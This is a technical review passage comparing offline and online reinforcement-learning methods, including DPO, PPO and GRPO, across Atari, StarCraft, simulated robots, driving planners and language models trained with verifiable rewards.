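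The likely explanation is that the frozen agent rarely took some actions. Suppose a game has ten actions, and the agent picks its favourite 99% of the time and a random action otherwise. Each of the other nine actions then appears about once in 1,000 steps. A network can predict the data well and still be wrong about these actions, because they contribute so little to its loss. If it overrates one of them enough to rank it first in some state, the copy will choose that action every time it reaches that state.

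Several other results fit this explanation. When the active learner took more random actions, the passive learner came closer to matching it. Randomness in the game itself had no such effect, since it added no information about untried actions. A larger store of past play mostly delayed the passive learner's failure. Extra training on the same data made the passive learner worse, so too little training wasn't the problem. The network's flexibility also mattered. A passive learner that shared all but the last layer with the active learner, and trained only that last layer, performed as well as the active learner.

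The passive learner's deficit shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of its training data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did. The learner had to keep producing some of its own data as its policy changed, but not all of it.

This experiment doesn't show how good offline training can get, because the passive learner used an algorithm designed for online training, without the pessimism that Kumar and colleagues added to Q-learning for fixed datasets. Its store of data was also fairly small. An earlier study got strong offline results on Atari using all 200 million steps of a training run, and Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that dataset size explains the difference.

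### StarCraft from human games

*AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) tested offline methods on StarCraft II, a much harder game in which two players gather resources and build armies on a map they can only partly see. A player has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, compared with at most 18 in Atari, so any dataset leaves nearly all of them untried. The reward is exact, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

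The dataset contained about 1.4 million games, or more than 30 years of play, between people in roughly the top 22% of ranked players. Researchers could run the game to test a policy but not to collect more training data. Every successful agent began by copying the human players, and the best ones then improved by using the results of the stored games. The table gives their ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often each will win.

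| Agent | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| The game's "very hard" built-in bot | 1000 |
| Copy of the human players | 1380 |
| The copy, trained further on wins by top players | 1485 |
| Offline actor-critic, which improves the copy using estimated values | 1548 |
| Copy with value estimates, which searches ahead while playing | 1578 |
| Original AlphaStar, trained on human games only | 1545 |
| Original AlphaStar after online training | 2968 |

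The best offline agent is 1,390 points behind the online one. On the usual Elo formula, it would win about one game in 3,000.

Some of this gap has other causes. The original AlphaStar had a separate network for each of the game's three playable races, which have different units, while the benchmark's agents had to play all three with one network. The original AlphaStar before online training is a fairer starting point, because it also had separate networks. Online training took it from 1545 to 2968, a gain of 1,423 points. But the online agent also used several orders of magnitude more computing power than the offline ones, and the benchmark includes no comparison at equal computing power.

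Some results suggest that more computing or more games of the same kind would not have closed the gap. The copying agent learned almost as much from 10% of the games as from all of them. The standard version, which had no memory of earlier moments in the game, stopped improving after about 10 billion training examples. A version with memory kept improving, but doubling its training raised its win rate against the bot only from 85% to 89%.

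Many offline methods that did well on simpler problems failed here. An agent trained by offline Q-learning never beat the built-in bot. Four other methods that also estimate the value of each action, but were designed for fixed data, won about 83% to 84% of their games against the bot, no more than the agent that only copied human players. The successful methods estimated how well the human players would do from each state, kept that estimate fixed, and used it to improve the copied policy. When the actor-critic agent kept updating its estimates to match its own changing policy, its win rate rose at first and then fell.

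Mathieu and colleagues point out that someone could stop training when performance peaks, but finding the peak requires running the game, which their training rules didn't allow. A company with a cheap simulator can test an offline policy as often as it likes and keep the best version, even if it never trains on the test games.

The reward is exact, but it is also an imperfect measure of how well someone played because it depends on the opponent's strength. The dataset gives a reward of 1 to the moves of a beginner who beats another beginner and −1 to those of a professional who loses to another professional, even though the professional would beat the beginner. The copied policy partly accounts for this because the player's ranking is one of its inputs. Online training can address it more directly by changing the opponents as the agent improves.

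### A billion steps from a simulator

The StarCraft data came from games people had already played, so the researchers couldn't choose what it contained. When a simulator is cheap to run, researchers can instead generate a far larger dataset that covers the task. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tried this with simulated robots in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, generating up to a billion steps for each task, 1,000 times as many as in a standard offline dataset.

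The experiments used four of the hardest tasks in OGBench, a collection of simulated problems for offline learning. In one, a robot arm moves eight cubes to given positions. In two others, the arm solves "Lights Out" puzzles by pressing buttons, 20 in one puzzle and 24 in the other. In the fourth, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. The data came from scripts that made the robots move random cubes, press random buttons or wander through the maze. Rewards didn't need to be stored, because a program can score the same data for any goal by checking whether each state matches it.

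To remove common difficulties, the researchers also gave the learners exact positions instead of camera images and left out test goals that might require the robot to go beyond what the data covered. They trained one method that copies the data and three established offline reinforcement-learning methods, including implicit Q-learning. Each trained on datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion steps.

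Even with a billion steps, all four methods failed completely on the eight cubes, and their success rates on the other tasks often levelled off far below 100%.

Park and colleagues checked whether the data were the problem by testing the same methods on easier versions of the tasks, with data from the same kind of script. With two cubes, or a puzzle with 16 buttons, the methods generally improved well as the dataset grew. The researchers then tried networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters and eight days of training. These did better on some tasks but didn't master them. Changing the learning rate, batch size, type of network and length of training didn't solve the problem either. Five times as much training helped the humanoid in the maze but made little difference elsewhere.

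### Errors that grow with the length of the task

Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was the horizon, the number of steps between a decision and the result that matters. A network's estimates are never exact, so errors like those that spread between junctions in the delivery company's logs can build up even when the data include every action.

The test used a lock with 256 to 4,096 positions. Each position had one right action, which moved the learner forward, and one wrong action, which sent it back to the start. Every step gave a reward of −1 until the lock opened. The dataset covered all positions evenly, unlike a log of random attempts, so missing data could not explain a failure.

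They compared ordinary Q-learning, which looks one step ahead, with a version that looks 64 steps ahead. For a method that looks $n$ steps ahead, the target is

$$y=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i}+\gamma^n\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+n},a').$$

The sum contains $n$ actual rewards from the data, and only the last term is an estimate. In a lock with 4,096 positions, information about the end passes through about 4,096 estimates to reach the start if $n=1$, but only 64 if $n=64$. If each estimate adds an error of 0.1 steps in the same direction, the total error at the start is about 410 steps with $n=1$ and 6.4 with $n=64$. A wrong choice at the first position loses only one step, so even fairly small errors can make it unclear which action is right.

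As the lock got longer, the one-step method's performance fell faster. Both methods fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step method's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors were larger at positions further from the end. Larger networks and slower learning helped little. This is strong evidence that long chains of estimates cause trouble even with complete data, because the comparison changes the number of steps each target covers while keeping the task and basic algorithm the same. The two methods could use slightly different datasets, since covering every action evenly isn't the same as covering every sequence of 64 actions evenly. For fairness, the researchers tried both kinds of dataset with each method and used the better result.

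Long tasks can also be hard for the policy, even if the values are perfect, because one network has to work out the arm's next small movement from the positions of eight cubes and their distant goals. A hierarchical policy splits this into two easier decisions. One network chooses a subgoal a short way ahead, such as a position for the next cube, and another chooses the movements that reach it.

Looking several steps ahead greatly improved an existing method on many of the robot tasks, with no change to the network sizes or the rest of the training objective. Splitting the policy in two helped on a different set of tasks. On the eight-cube task, it was hard to get any success without this split, and even a method that only copied the data improved when it chose subgoals first.

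Park and colleagues combined the two ideas in SHARSA. It trains one network to propose subgoals like the states reached after $n$ steps in the data, and another to copy the actions that led there. A third network estimates how useful each subgoal is for reaching the final goal. When the robot acts, the program samples several subgoals, picks the one with the highest estimated value and uses the second network to choose actions towards it. SHARSA and a variant were the only methods with more than trivial success on all four tasks, but no method mastered all four with a billion steps.

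The drawback of looking $n$ steps ahead is that it uses the actions the scripts happened to take, so the method works best if the data are already nearly optimal over short stretches. Data from a script that picks up a cube efficiently but chooses the cube at random meet this condition, whereas a log of random arm movements would not.

Park and colleagues' results show that using a simulator to generate more data isn't enough to make standard offline methods work. They didn't train an online learner on these tasks, so their results can't tell us how much better one would have done. Policy gradient methods that score complete rollouts avoid the chain of estimates, but they need rewards to learn from, and a robot that must place eight cubes would rarely earn one at first.

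### Fine-tuning large robot policies

The learners in these experiments mostly started from scratch or from a copy of the data. Many robotics researchers now start with a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers train it on internet images and text and on recordings of many robots, then fine-tune it for particular tasks.

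*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared PPO, GRPO and a form of DPO for this last step. It used OpenVLA, which is built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, in the robot simulator ManiSkill. A robot arm had to pick up an object from a table and put it on a plate. The training tasks included 16 objects and 16 table surfaces, with varying positions for the object and plate. The program gave a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it correctly.

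This form of DPO compares complete attempts. It uses the same loss as ordinary DPO, but replaces the probability of an answer with the probability of all the robot's actions in an attempt. The researchers computed the preference pairs from a known reward, although a simulator could have produced more attempts.

PPO did best, while GRPO and DPO struggled to learn the task. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons for DPO's poor result: the rewards were so sparse that better and worse attempts often scored the same, and the robot met situations during use that differed from those in the offline dataset. Both reasons are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them separately.

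PPO had three advantages that DPO lacked. It learned from new attempts, it learned from the rewards themselves, and its critic, the part of the network that supplies its baseline, let it judge individual steps. The experiment therefore shows which complete method worked better in this simulator, but not how much of the difference came from training DPO on fixed data.

DPO may also have been hurt by comparing attempts that began from different starting positions. Its derivation assumes that both attempts in a pair are at the same task, but Liu and colleagues note that it is hard to obtain contrasting robot attempts from the same starting position. If one attempt starts with the object close to the plate and the other with it far away, the preference may only reflect which start was easier. A simulator that can return to a saved state could fix this by running both attempts from the same start.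 Liu and colleagues did this for one version of GRPO, which still did worse than PPO.

They also compared PPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies demonstrations. A motion-planning program produced the demonstrations, and the researchers tried using up to 64,000 of them. Success levelled off at about 16,000, so they used that number for the comparison. PPO started from a model that had seen only 140 demonstrations and then learned from its own attempts. Its training took about 42 hours on one graphics processor.

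| Test condition | Copying 16,000 demonstrations | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Strong visual distortion of the robot and objects | 55.7% | 63.0% |
| New objects | 45.3% | 71.4% |
| New starting pose for the robot | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% |

The largest differences appeared when the robot started in an unfamiliar pose or the object moved during the attempt. The demonstrations followed the motion planner's paths closely, while PPO's attempts covered a much wider range of positions. The PPO policy had also learned to try again after a failed grasp, whereas the policy trained on demonstrations often carried on as if the grasp had worked, probably because the planner's successful demonstrations contained no failed grasps. This pattern is consistent with coverage being the main problem, and the plateau suggests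 that more demonstrations from the same planner wouldn't have helped. But PPO also received rewards, which the copying method never used, so the two methods again differed in both data and training signal.

### PPO and GRPO in the same simulator

GRPO's poor result in this experiment calls for some caution, because later work made GRPO perform much better on similar tasks. In *RLinf-VLA*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a software system for training robot models and tested both methods on 25 pick-and-place tasks in ManiSkill. OpenVLA-OFT, the second model in the table, plans several movements at a time.

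| Model and test | Before online training | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, familiar conditions | 53.9% | 84.4% | 96.1% |
| OpenVLA, new conditions | 39.1% | 75.2% | 81.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, familiar conditions | 28.1% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, new conditions | 18.3% | 60.6% | 77.1% |

PPO was better in every row, but GRPO clearly learned the tasks. Its success depended partly on details that its basic formula doesn't specify. Zang and colleagues discarded groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, because these provide no useful comparison. Without this filter, OpenVLA's training on ManiSkill collapsed after about 400 steps. On LIBERO, another set of robot tasks, ignoring whatever the robot did after succeeding and keeping long attempts from dominating the update also helped. With these changes, GRPO raised one model's average success rate on 130 LIBERO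 tasks from 42.1% to 98.1%.

*D-VLA* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on a different robot model, π0.5, which has about 3 billion parameters. All runs started from the same checkpoint, already fine-tuned on demonstrations, and lasted 300 training iterations on a ManiSkill task. The success rates below are averages over the last 50 iterations, measured on the attempts used for training, so they don't show how well the policies would handle new objects or positions.

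| Training software | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RLinf-VLA, with all parts sharing the same processors | 58.8% | 73.7% |
| RL-VLA³ | 63.8% | 80.0% |
| D-VLA | 78.7% | 86.3% |

With the newest software, PPO led GRPO by 7.6 percentage points. Changing the software while keeping GRPO made a larger difference of 19.9 points between the first and last rows. Guo and colleagues kept the main model and optimisation settings the same across the systems. A developer who compared GRPO in one system with PPO in another could therefore mistake a difference in software for a difference between the methods.

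Even within one system, the comparison between PPO and GRPO isn't fully controlled. PPO trained on each batch twice and GRPO once, and only GRPO filtered out groups according to their rewards. GRPO also ran faster in D-VLA, at about 307 simulator steps per second compared with 184 for PPO, so a comparison after equal training time might have been more favorable to GRPO.

PPO and GRPO both learn online from the same kind of reward, so PPO's lead isn't direct evidence about offline data. It may still help explain why DPO failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a robot grasps an object correctly, carries it most of the way and then drops it. A single judgment of the whole attempt can make all its actions less likely, including the good grasp. PPO's critic can estimate that the robot was likely to succeed until the drop, which lets PPO concentrate the correction there. GRPO has no critic,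 and DPO on complete attempts has only one label for each pair. Some of DPO's deficit could therefore come from the lack of feedback on individual steps, which fresh data alone wouldn't fix.

Zang and colleagues also tested two versions of OpenVLA on a real robot that had to close a drawer. The first had learned from 20 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones, and the second had the same training followed by trial and error in simulation. Both succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts. The second pushed the drawer more directly, whereas the first sometimes copied an unnecessary rotation from its human demonstrators. Ten attempts are too few to show a difference in success rate, but the result suggests that online training in simulation can improve how a robot does a task even when it doesn't change how often the robot succeeds.

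### Driving from pairs and driving from practice

A driving planner can also learn from preferences that a simulator supplies. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is motivated by a weakness of training planners to imitate human drivers. A planner trained this way may propose a path very close to the human one that clips a parked car, and a loss that measures only the distance between the two paths treats this as a small error.

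NAVSIM, the benchmark used for DriveDPO, scores a proposed path by simulating it for four seconds while the other road users move as they did in a recording. A path that leaves the drivable area or causes a collision with another vehicle scores zero. Otherwise the score depends on progress, the time left before a possible collision, and comfort. DriveDPO first trains the planner on a combination of these scores and similarity to human driving. It then samples paths from the planner and pairs a good one with an unsafe one that resembles human driving. Training on these pairs targets mistakes that imitation tends to miss.

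DriveDPO scored 90.0 out of 100, compared with 88.1 for DiffusionDrive, an earlier planner trained by imitation. The two planners have different designs, and DriveDPO used simulator scores before it formed any preference pairs, so the preference stage can't be credited with the whole 1.9-point difference. The test also ends after one short path and the other vehicles don't react, so errors have little chance to build up as they would on a long drive.

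In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy entirely in Gigaflow, a fast simulator they built in which the same policy controls many vehicles at once. Gigaflow can produce 42 years of driving experience per hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. After 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, the policy achieved the best results at the time on three driving benchmarks, although it had not trained on any human driving. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

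These results show that a known reward and a fast simulator can be enough to learn to drive well in simulation. They aren't evidence that self-play beats preference pairs, because the planners solve different problems. Gigaflow's policy receives the positions of nearby vehicles directly, while DriveDPO's planner works from sensor data. The two also differ in their networks, rewards and amount of training.

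Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) ran a narrower test in *CaRL*, with planners that also receive exact information about the traffic. They trained with PPO and compared a popular reward, which adds up many separate terms, with a simpler one based on how much of the route the car completes. In the simpler version, serious mistakes end the drive and smaller ones reduce the reward. When the researchers increased the number of examples in each update, PPO failed with the popular reward but improved with the simpler one, which let them train on 300 million steps in one simulator and 500 million in another. Both rewards were known exactly and simulation was available for both, so the choice of reward alone determined whether online training benefited from more data.

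## Language models whose answers can be checked

Unlike a robot or a car, a language model needs no separate simulator to train. If a program can check the model's answers, the reward is known too. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives unit tests for code, answer verifiers and theorem provers as examples of such programs. Researchers call training with these rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

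The marks are often just 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Rewards and preferences then differ unusually little, because a pair with one correct and one wrong answer gives both rewards exactly. The pair omits only how hard the problem was, since it looks the same whether the model solves the problem in one of eight attempts or in seven. If a model trained on stored pairs does much worse than one trained online on the marks, the most likely cause is the stored answers.

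### Changing how often the model writes new answers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared offline and online training directly in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained one copy of a model, used a second copy to write the answers, and varied how many training steps passed before the second copy received the latest weights. Training is offline if the second copy never receives them, online if it receives them after every step, and semi-online if it receives them less often.

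The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 260,000 problems with known final answers from the NuminaMath collection. A program marked the model's answers and treated 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. For DPO, the researchers paired a random correct answer with a random wrong one for each problem, and skipped problems where the answers were all correct or all wrong. They also trained a model with GRPO, which used the marks directly and eight answers per problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of test problems.

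| Training method | New weights for the writing copy | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

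Offline DPO achieved about half the improvement of online DPO. Refreshing every 100 steps was enough to get the other half, even though the model worked through about 6,400 problems between refreshes. The NuminaMath results are the most precise, with standard errors of about half a point, compared with 4 to 7 points on AMC23. These errors come from sampling 50 answers to each problem, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

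Online DPO and GRPO scored within a point of each other on all three tests. Using answers from a recent version of the model therefore mattered more than the choice between pairs and rewards, and the answers didn't have to come from the latest version. Performance hardly changed when Lanchantin and colleagues made fuller use of the same correctness scores, by pairing every correct answer with every wrong one or by adding GRPO's loss to DPO's. This may not hold for rewards with many possible values, where a pair leaves out more information. GRPO also had a much weaker KL penalty than DPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using pairs or rewards.

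The offline and online DPO runs also differed in their reference policy. The semi-online and online runs updated it along with the copy of the model that writes answers, while the offline run kept the starting model as its reference. Some of the five-point gap on Math500 could therefore come from updating the reference policy rather than from training on fresh answers. Online DPO with a fixed reference policy was prone to a collapse in which the answers became very short and the model did worse.

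Lanchantin and colleagues also trained models to follow general instructions, keeping the reference policy fixed in every run. On AlpacaEval, where another language model compares answers, the win rate was 53% for offline DPO, 82% with a refresh every 10 steps, and 83% for online DPO. Fresh answers can therefore help a lot even when the reference policy is fixed. However, the rewards in this experiment came from a learned model, not an exact checker.

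### How old the answers can get

Generating new answers less often saves time, because the model can write many answers in parallel without waiting for each training step. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, tested how rarely GRPO can do this. In the usual setup, the model writes new answers about every four updates, or 1,024 times in a run of 4,096 updates. In their version, it did so only four times. Each time, the model wrote a large set of answers, a program scored them, and the model trained on them for the next 1,024 updates. On four of the five models they tested, average accuracy in mathematics matched or beat that of ordinary GRPO, and training was about 1.5 times faster on average.

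Ordinary GRPO, which clips its updates as PPO does, can't train reliably on answers this old. With the standard clipping limit of 20%, more and more tokens stopped contributing to training, and accuracy levelled off early. With a much looser limit, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to the wrong answers. Training repeatedly lowers the probability of the same stored wrong answers, until the model would almost never write even the beginning of one. GRPO still adjusts the later tokens, although the model is now very unlikely to reach them. They prevented the collapse by dropping a wrong answer once the probability of any of its tokens had fallen below a tiny fraction of its original value, such as one ten-thousandth. Ignoring only those very unlikely tokens didn't help, because the damage came from the tokens after them.

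Much smaller delays were harmful in other experiments. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for all three algorithms tested on Qwen3-8B-Base as the number of updates per set of answers rose from 4 to 16. *ECHO-2* (2026) describes a system that generates answers on many machines and lets generation lag behind training by a limited amount. With a limit of up to 6, reward and accuracy stayed within about 5% of a run without delay, but a limit of 11 could make ordinary GRPO unstable.

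These results are less contradictory than they look, because the number of updates is a poor measure of how outdated an answer is. A policy that takes small steps may change less in 100 updates than another does in 10. *ECHO-2* cites an analysis in which the highest stable learning rate falls roughly in proportion to the delay. The loss also matters. Lanchantin and colleagues' DPO runs needed no special treatment of old tokens when they refreshed every 100 steps. *RLAX* (2025), another paper on large training systems, finds that the effect of delay depends on the task and recommends trial runs before a full experiment.

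### Comparisons on newer models

Whether online training is worthwhile also depends on the starting model. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared methods on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO reached 32.5%, slightly below the best offline methods, and used 46 times as much compute. With 1.5 billion parameters, it reached 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for copying worked solutions and 49.8% for offline DPO. The paper attributes this to the larger model writing enough correct answers for online training to build on.

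Changing DPO's loss didn't close this gap. None of the 20 variants tested at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each, did significantly better than the original, and one did significantly worse. But the online method differed from DPO in both its data and its signal, so comparing the two methods can't separate their effects the way Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment did.

On a fixed set of answers, training directly on the rewards can work less well than training on pairs of better and worse answers. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B with several offline methods. On GSM8K, DPO beat both an offline version of GRPO and several methods that copy answers. In the other study, DPO did worse than simple copying at 1.5 billion parameters, so the ranking of offline methods evidently depends on the model and the data.

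### Writing programs that pass tests

An earlier study, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), found a much larger gap between DPO and online training with rewards for Code Llama models trained on competition programming problems. A program earned a reward of 10 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise, and the same tests supplied the labels for DPO.

On CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, offline DPO used correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. The table shows the share of test problems solved when the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted up to ten that passed the public tests.

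| Training of the 34-billion-parameter model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Copying correct programs | 15.2% |
| Offline DPO | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

After one pass through the data, the offline model wrote many meaningless code fragments. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' warning that DPO can move probability to answers absent from the data.

Iterative DPO, which labels new programs from the model between rounds of training, did only slightly better. Xu and colleagues tested only this kind of DPO on APPS, another set of programming problems. The same large model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems after training to copy correct programs, 34.2% after iterative DPO and 44.4% after PPO. Because iterative DPO is semi-online, these results don't show how stored pairs compare with fresh ones on APPS, but they do show that fresh pairs with nearly perfect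 labels aren't always enough for DPO to match PPO.

One possible reason is that many pairs included a program the model hadn't written. The model wrote five programs for each APPS problem, and if all of them failed, Xu and colleagues used a correct program from the dataset as the winner. On hard problems, DPO therefore often compared the model's own mistake with a program the model was unlikely to write. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems.

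PPO's success also depended on careful tuning. With a small batch and no advantage normalisation, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, far fewer than iterative DPO. Normalisation raised this to 38.1%, a larger batch to 42.3%, and a slowly moving reference policy to 44.4%. More tuning might have improved DPO as well, so the gap between the two methods doesn't reliably measure how much performance is lost by training on preference pairs.

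### Why fresh answers help

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, investigated the cause of this gap on summarisation and chat tasks. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training and changed only the source of the answers. A model with 11 billion parameters, whose preferences were treated as the ground truth, labelled a stored set of answer pairs. The offline policy trained on these pairs directly. For the online policy, the researchers first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs, then used it to label new answers as the policy generated them.

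Online and offline policies were compared at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, because otherwise one method might look better only because it had moved further. At equal distances, the online policies generally did better on all four tasks, and their best results were also higher. The second finding matters more when the reward is known, because there is less reason to limit the distance. In both kinds of training, the true judge's ratings eventually fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. This is over-optimisation, in which the training score keeps improving while the quality it should measure gets worse.

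Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations for the gap, including that online training covers a wider range of answers. To test this one, they saved every pair from an online run and trained an offline policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run exactly, so they shuffled them. On most tasks, the resulting policy did little better than one trained on the ordinary stored file, even though the shuffled pairs contained everything the online policy had learned from. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that answers can be somewhat out of date without hurting training.

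The researchers also tested whether the stored answers weren't good enough. They replaced them with answers from a fully trained online policy, but the offline policy improved only slightly on its starting point. Stored pairs worked better when at least one answer in each came from the starting policy. Better answers apparently help little if the policy is unlikely to write anything like them.

Poor accuracy in telling good answers from bad ones doesn't explain the gap either. On the stored pairs, the offline policy's implicit rewards favored the preferred answer 60% to 70% of the time. The online policy's did so less than 50% of the time, yet it wrote better answers. Offline training often reached its higher accuracy by making both answers in a pair less likely, with a larger drop for the rejected answer.

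The last two explanations concerned the loss and the size of the network. When the researchers dropped the comparison and trained the policy to copy the winner of each pair, online training still did better on most tasks. But with this loss, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training, so wider coverage may explain more of the gap for some methods than for others. The gap narrowed slowly as the network grew, but it remained at 11 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

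These results suggest that a comparison between answers is most useful while the model is still likely to write those answers. Suppose a model first makes arithmetic mistakes and, after learning to avoid them, starts leaving out necessary steps. Online training supplies examples of each fault while the model is making it. With a shuffled offline dataset, the model trains on many examples of missing steps before it starts leaving steps out, and on many arithmetic mistakes after it has stopped making them.

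The online policy in this experiment had no better source of judgments than the offline one, because its preference model had learned from the same pairs. Tang and colleagues point out that in ordinary reinforcement learning the learner has the true reward, which gives online training a clear advantage. Surprisingly, online training still did better in this experiment without the true reward.

### When the two kinds of training should be equal

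Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under ideal conditions, online RLHF should have no advantage over DPO when both learn from the same preference pairs.

DPO already fits a reward to the pairs, the policy's implicit reward. Suppose RLHF's separate reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy network. Both methods then fit the same set of rewards to the same pairs, and the best fit is the implicit reward of DPO's policy $\hat\pi$. If online training maximises this reward with the usual KL penalty, its goal becomes

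$$\mathbb E_{\pi}\left[\beta\log\frac{\hat\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

The right-hand side is highest when $\pi=\hat\pi$, so online training ends with the policy that DPO already found. The theorem assumes that both methods find their exact optimum and that the policy network can represent the best fit. It doesn't depend on the number of pairs or on which answers they cover. New answers make no difference because their scores come from a reward model fitted only to the old pairs.

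The researchers trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with the same settings for both offline and online training. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the original pairs picked the best and worst as a new pair. With the same number of training steps, the online version won more often when GPT-4o judged the summaries. A round of new pairs also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human judgments. The advantage over offline DPO was 10 to 12 percentage points and stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller parts of the dataset.

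Swamy and colleagues accept that such gaps arise partly because DPO does less to keep the policy close to the reference policy, a difference Song and colleagues identified. But both versions here used the same penalty, so that can't be the whole explanation. The results also gave little support to the idea that the extra pairs make a good policy easier to find even though they add no information, just as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier to solve. If that were right, still more pairs should help further, but nearly tripling the number of posts barely improved the result.

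To check whether the reward model had an advantage because its training pairs came from many different policies, they also ran a test in which every training answer came from one policy, and online training still helped. The reward models judged new pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards did, including pairs similar to the training data, but this does not explain why a reward is easier to learn than a policy from the same pairs.

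### Checking can be easier than producing

Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Training tends to need less data to find simple rules, so a limited number of pairs can be enough to produce a good reward model but not an equally good policy. Online training then searches for a policy that does well under this simple reward, which rules out many policies that fit the pairs equally well but perform badly on other posts.

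In a maze, for example, a few sample routes are enough to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. But learning the best policy directly from examples requires evidence about which way to turn at every point.

Shi and colleagues make the difference precise for language models. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the reference policy's probability for each next token by $e^{q/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, where

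$$q=\beta\log\mathbb E_{\text{completions by }\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right].$$

The average is over all the ways the reference policy might finish the answer after that token. Suppose a mathematics problem has two possible first steps, and the reference policy reaches a correct answer 30% of the time after one and 10% after the other. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing the better step over the other by about three. To learn this, the policy network has to predict how likely each first step is to lead to a correct answer, whereas the checker only has to compare the final answer with the correct one.

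If this explanation is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when checking an answer is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first test, they limited summaries to two words, which makes writing much simpler. Another round of training on fresh pairs raised the win rate by only about one point. In the second, they ranked summaries by how many words they shared, in the same order, with a summary written by a person. A reward model can predict this score reliably only if it contains information about roughly what the person wrote, and a policy with that information could produce the summary itself. Online training gave no improvement in this test.

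These tests support the explanation, but they also changed other things. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve. In the word-matching test, the online learner also used a reward model trained on ranked pairs instead of the exact score. That model estimated how each new summary would compare with the person's. If the program had scored the new summaries directly, each score would have given the learner some information about the missing text.

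### What an exact checker adds

Swamy and colleagues' theorem does not cover a known reward. It would cover a reward model trained on a checker's old scores, but not a checker that scores every new answer. Suppose the stored data contains one program that passes a problem's tests and one that fails. If the model writes a third, a reward model trained on that data can only estimate whether the new program works. Running the tests determines whether it does, and the result may not follow from anything in the stored data. Each newly scored answer can therefore add information to the training data.

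For some mathematics problems, the winner in a preference pair ends with the correct final answer, so a program could use that answer to mark any other attempt at the same problem. DPO doesn't use the winner this way, and anyone who marked new attempts with it and trained on the results would have rebuilt the checker and begun training online.

Although the theorem doesn't apply here, offline training could still find the best policy with enough pairs covering enough answers, and Swamy and colleagues expect the gap between offline and online training to vanish with unlimited data. But when data is limited, online training with an exact checker gets both new information and examples of the model's current mistakes. Tang and colleagues' results with shuffled data suggest that those examples matter even when the information is the same.

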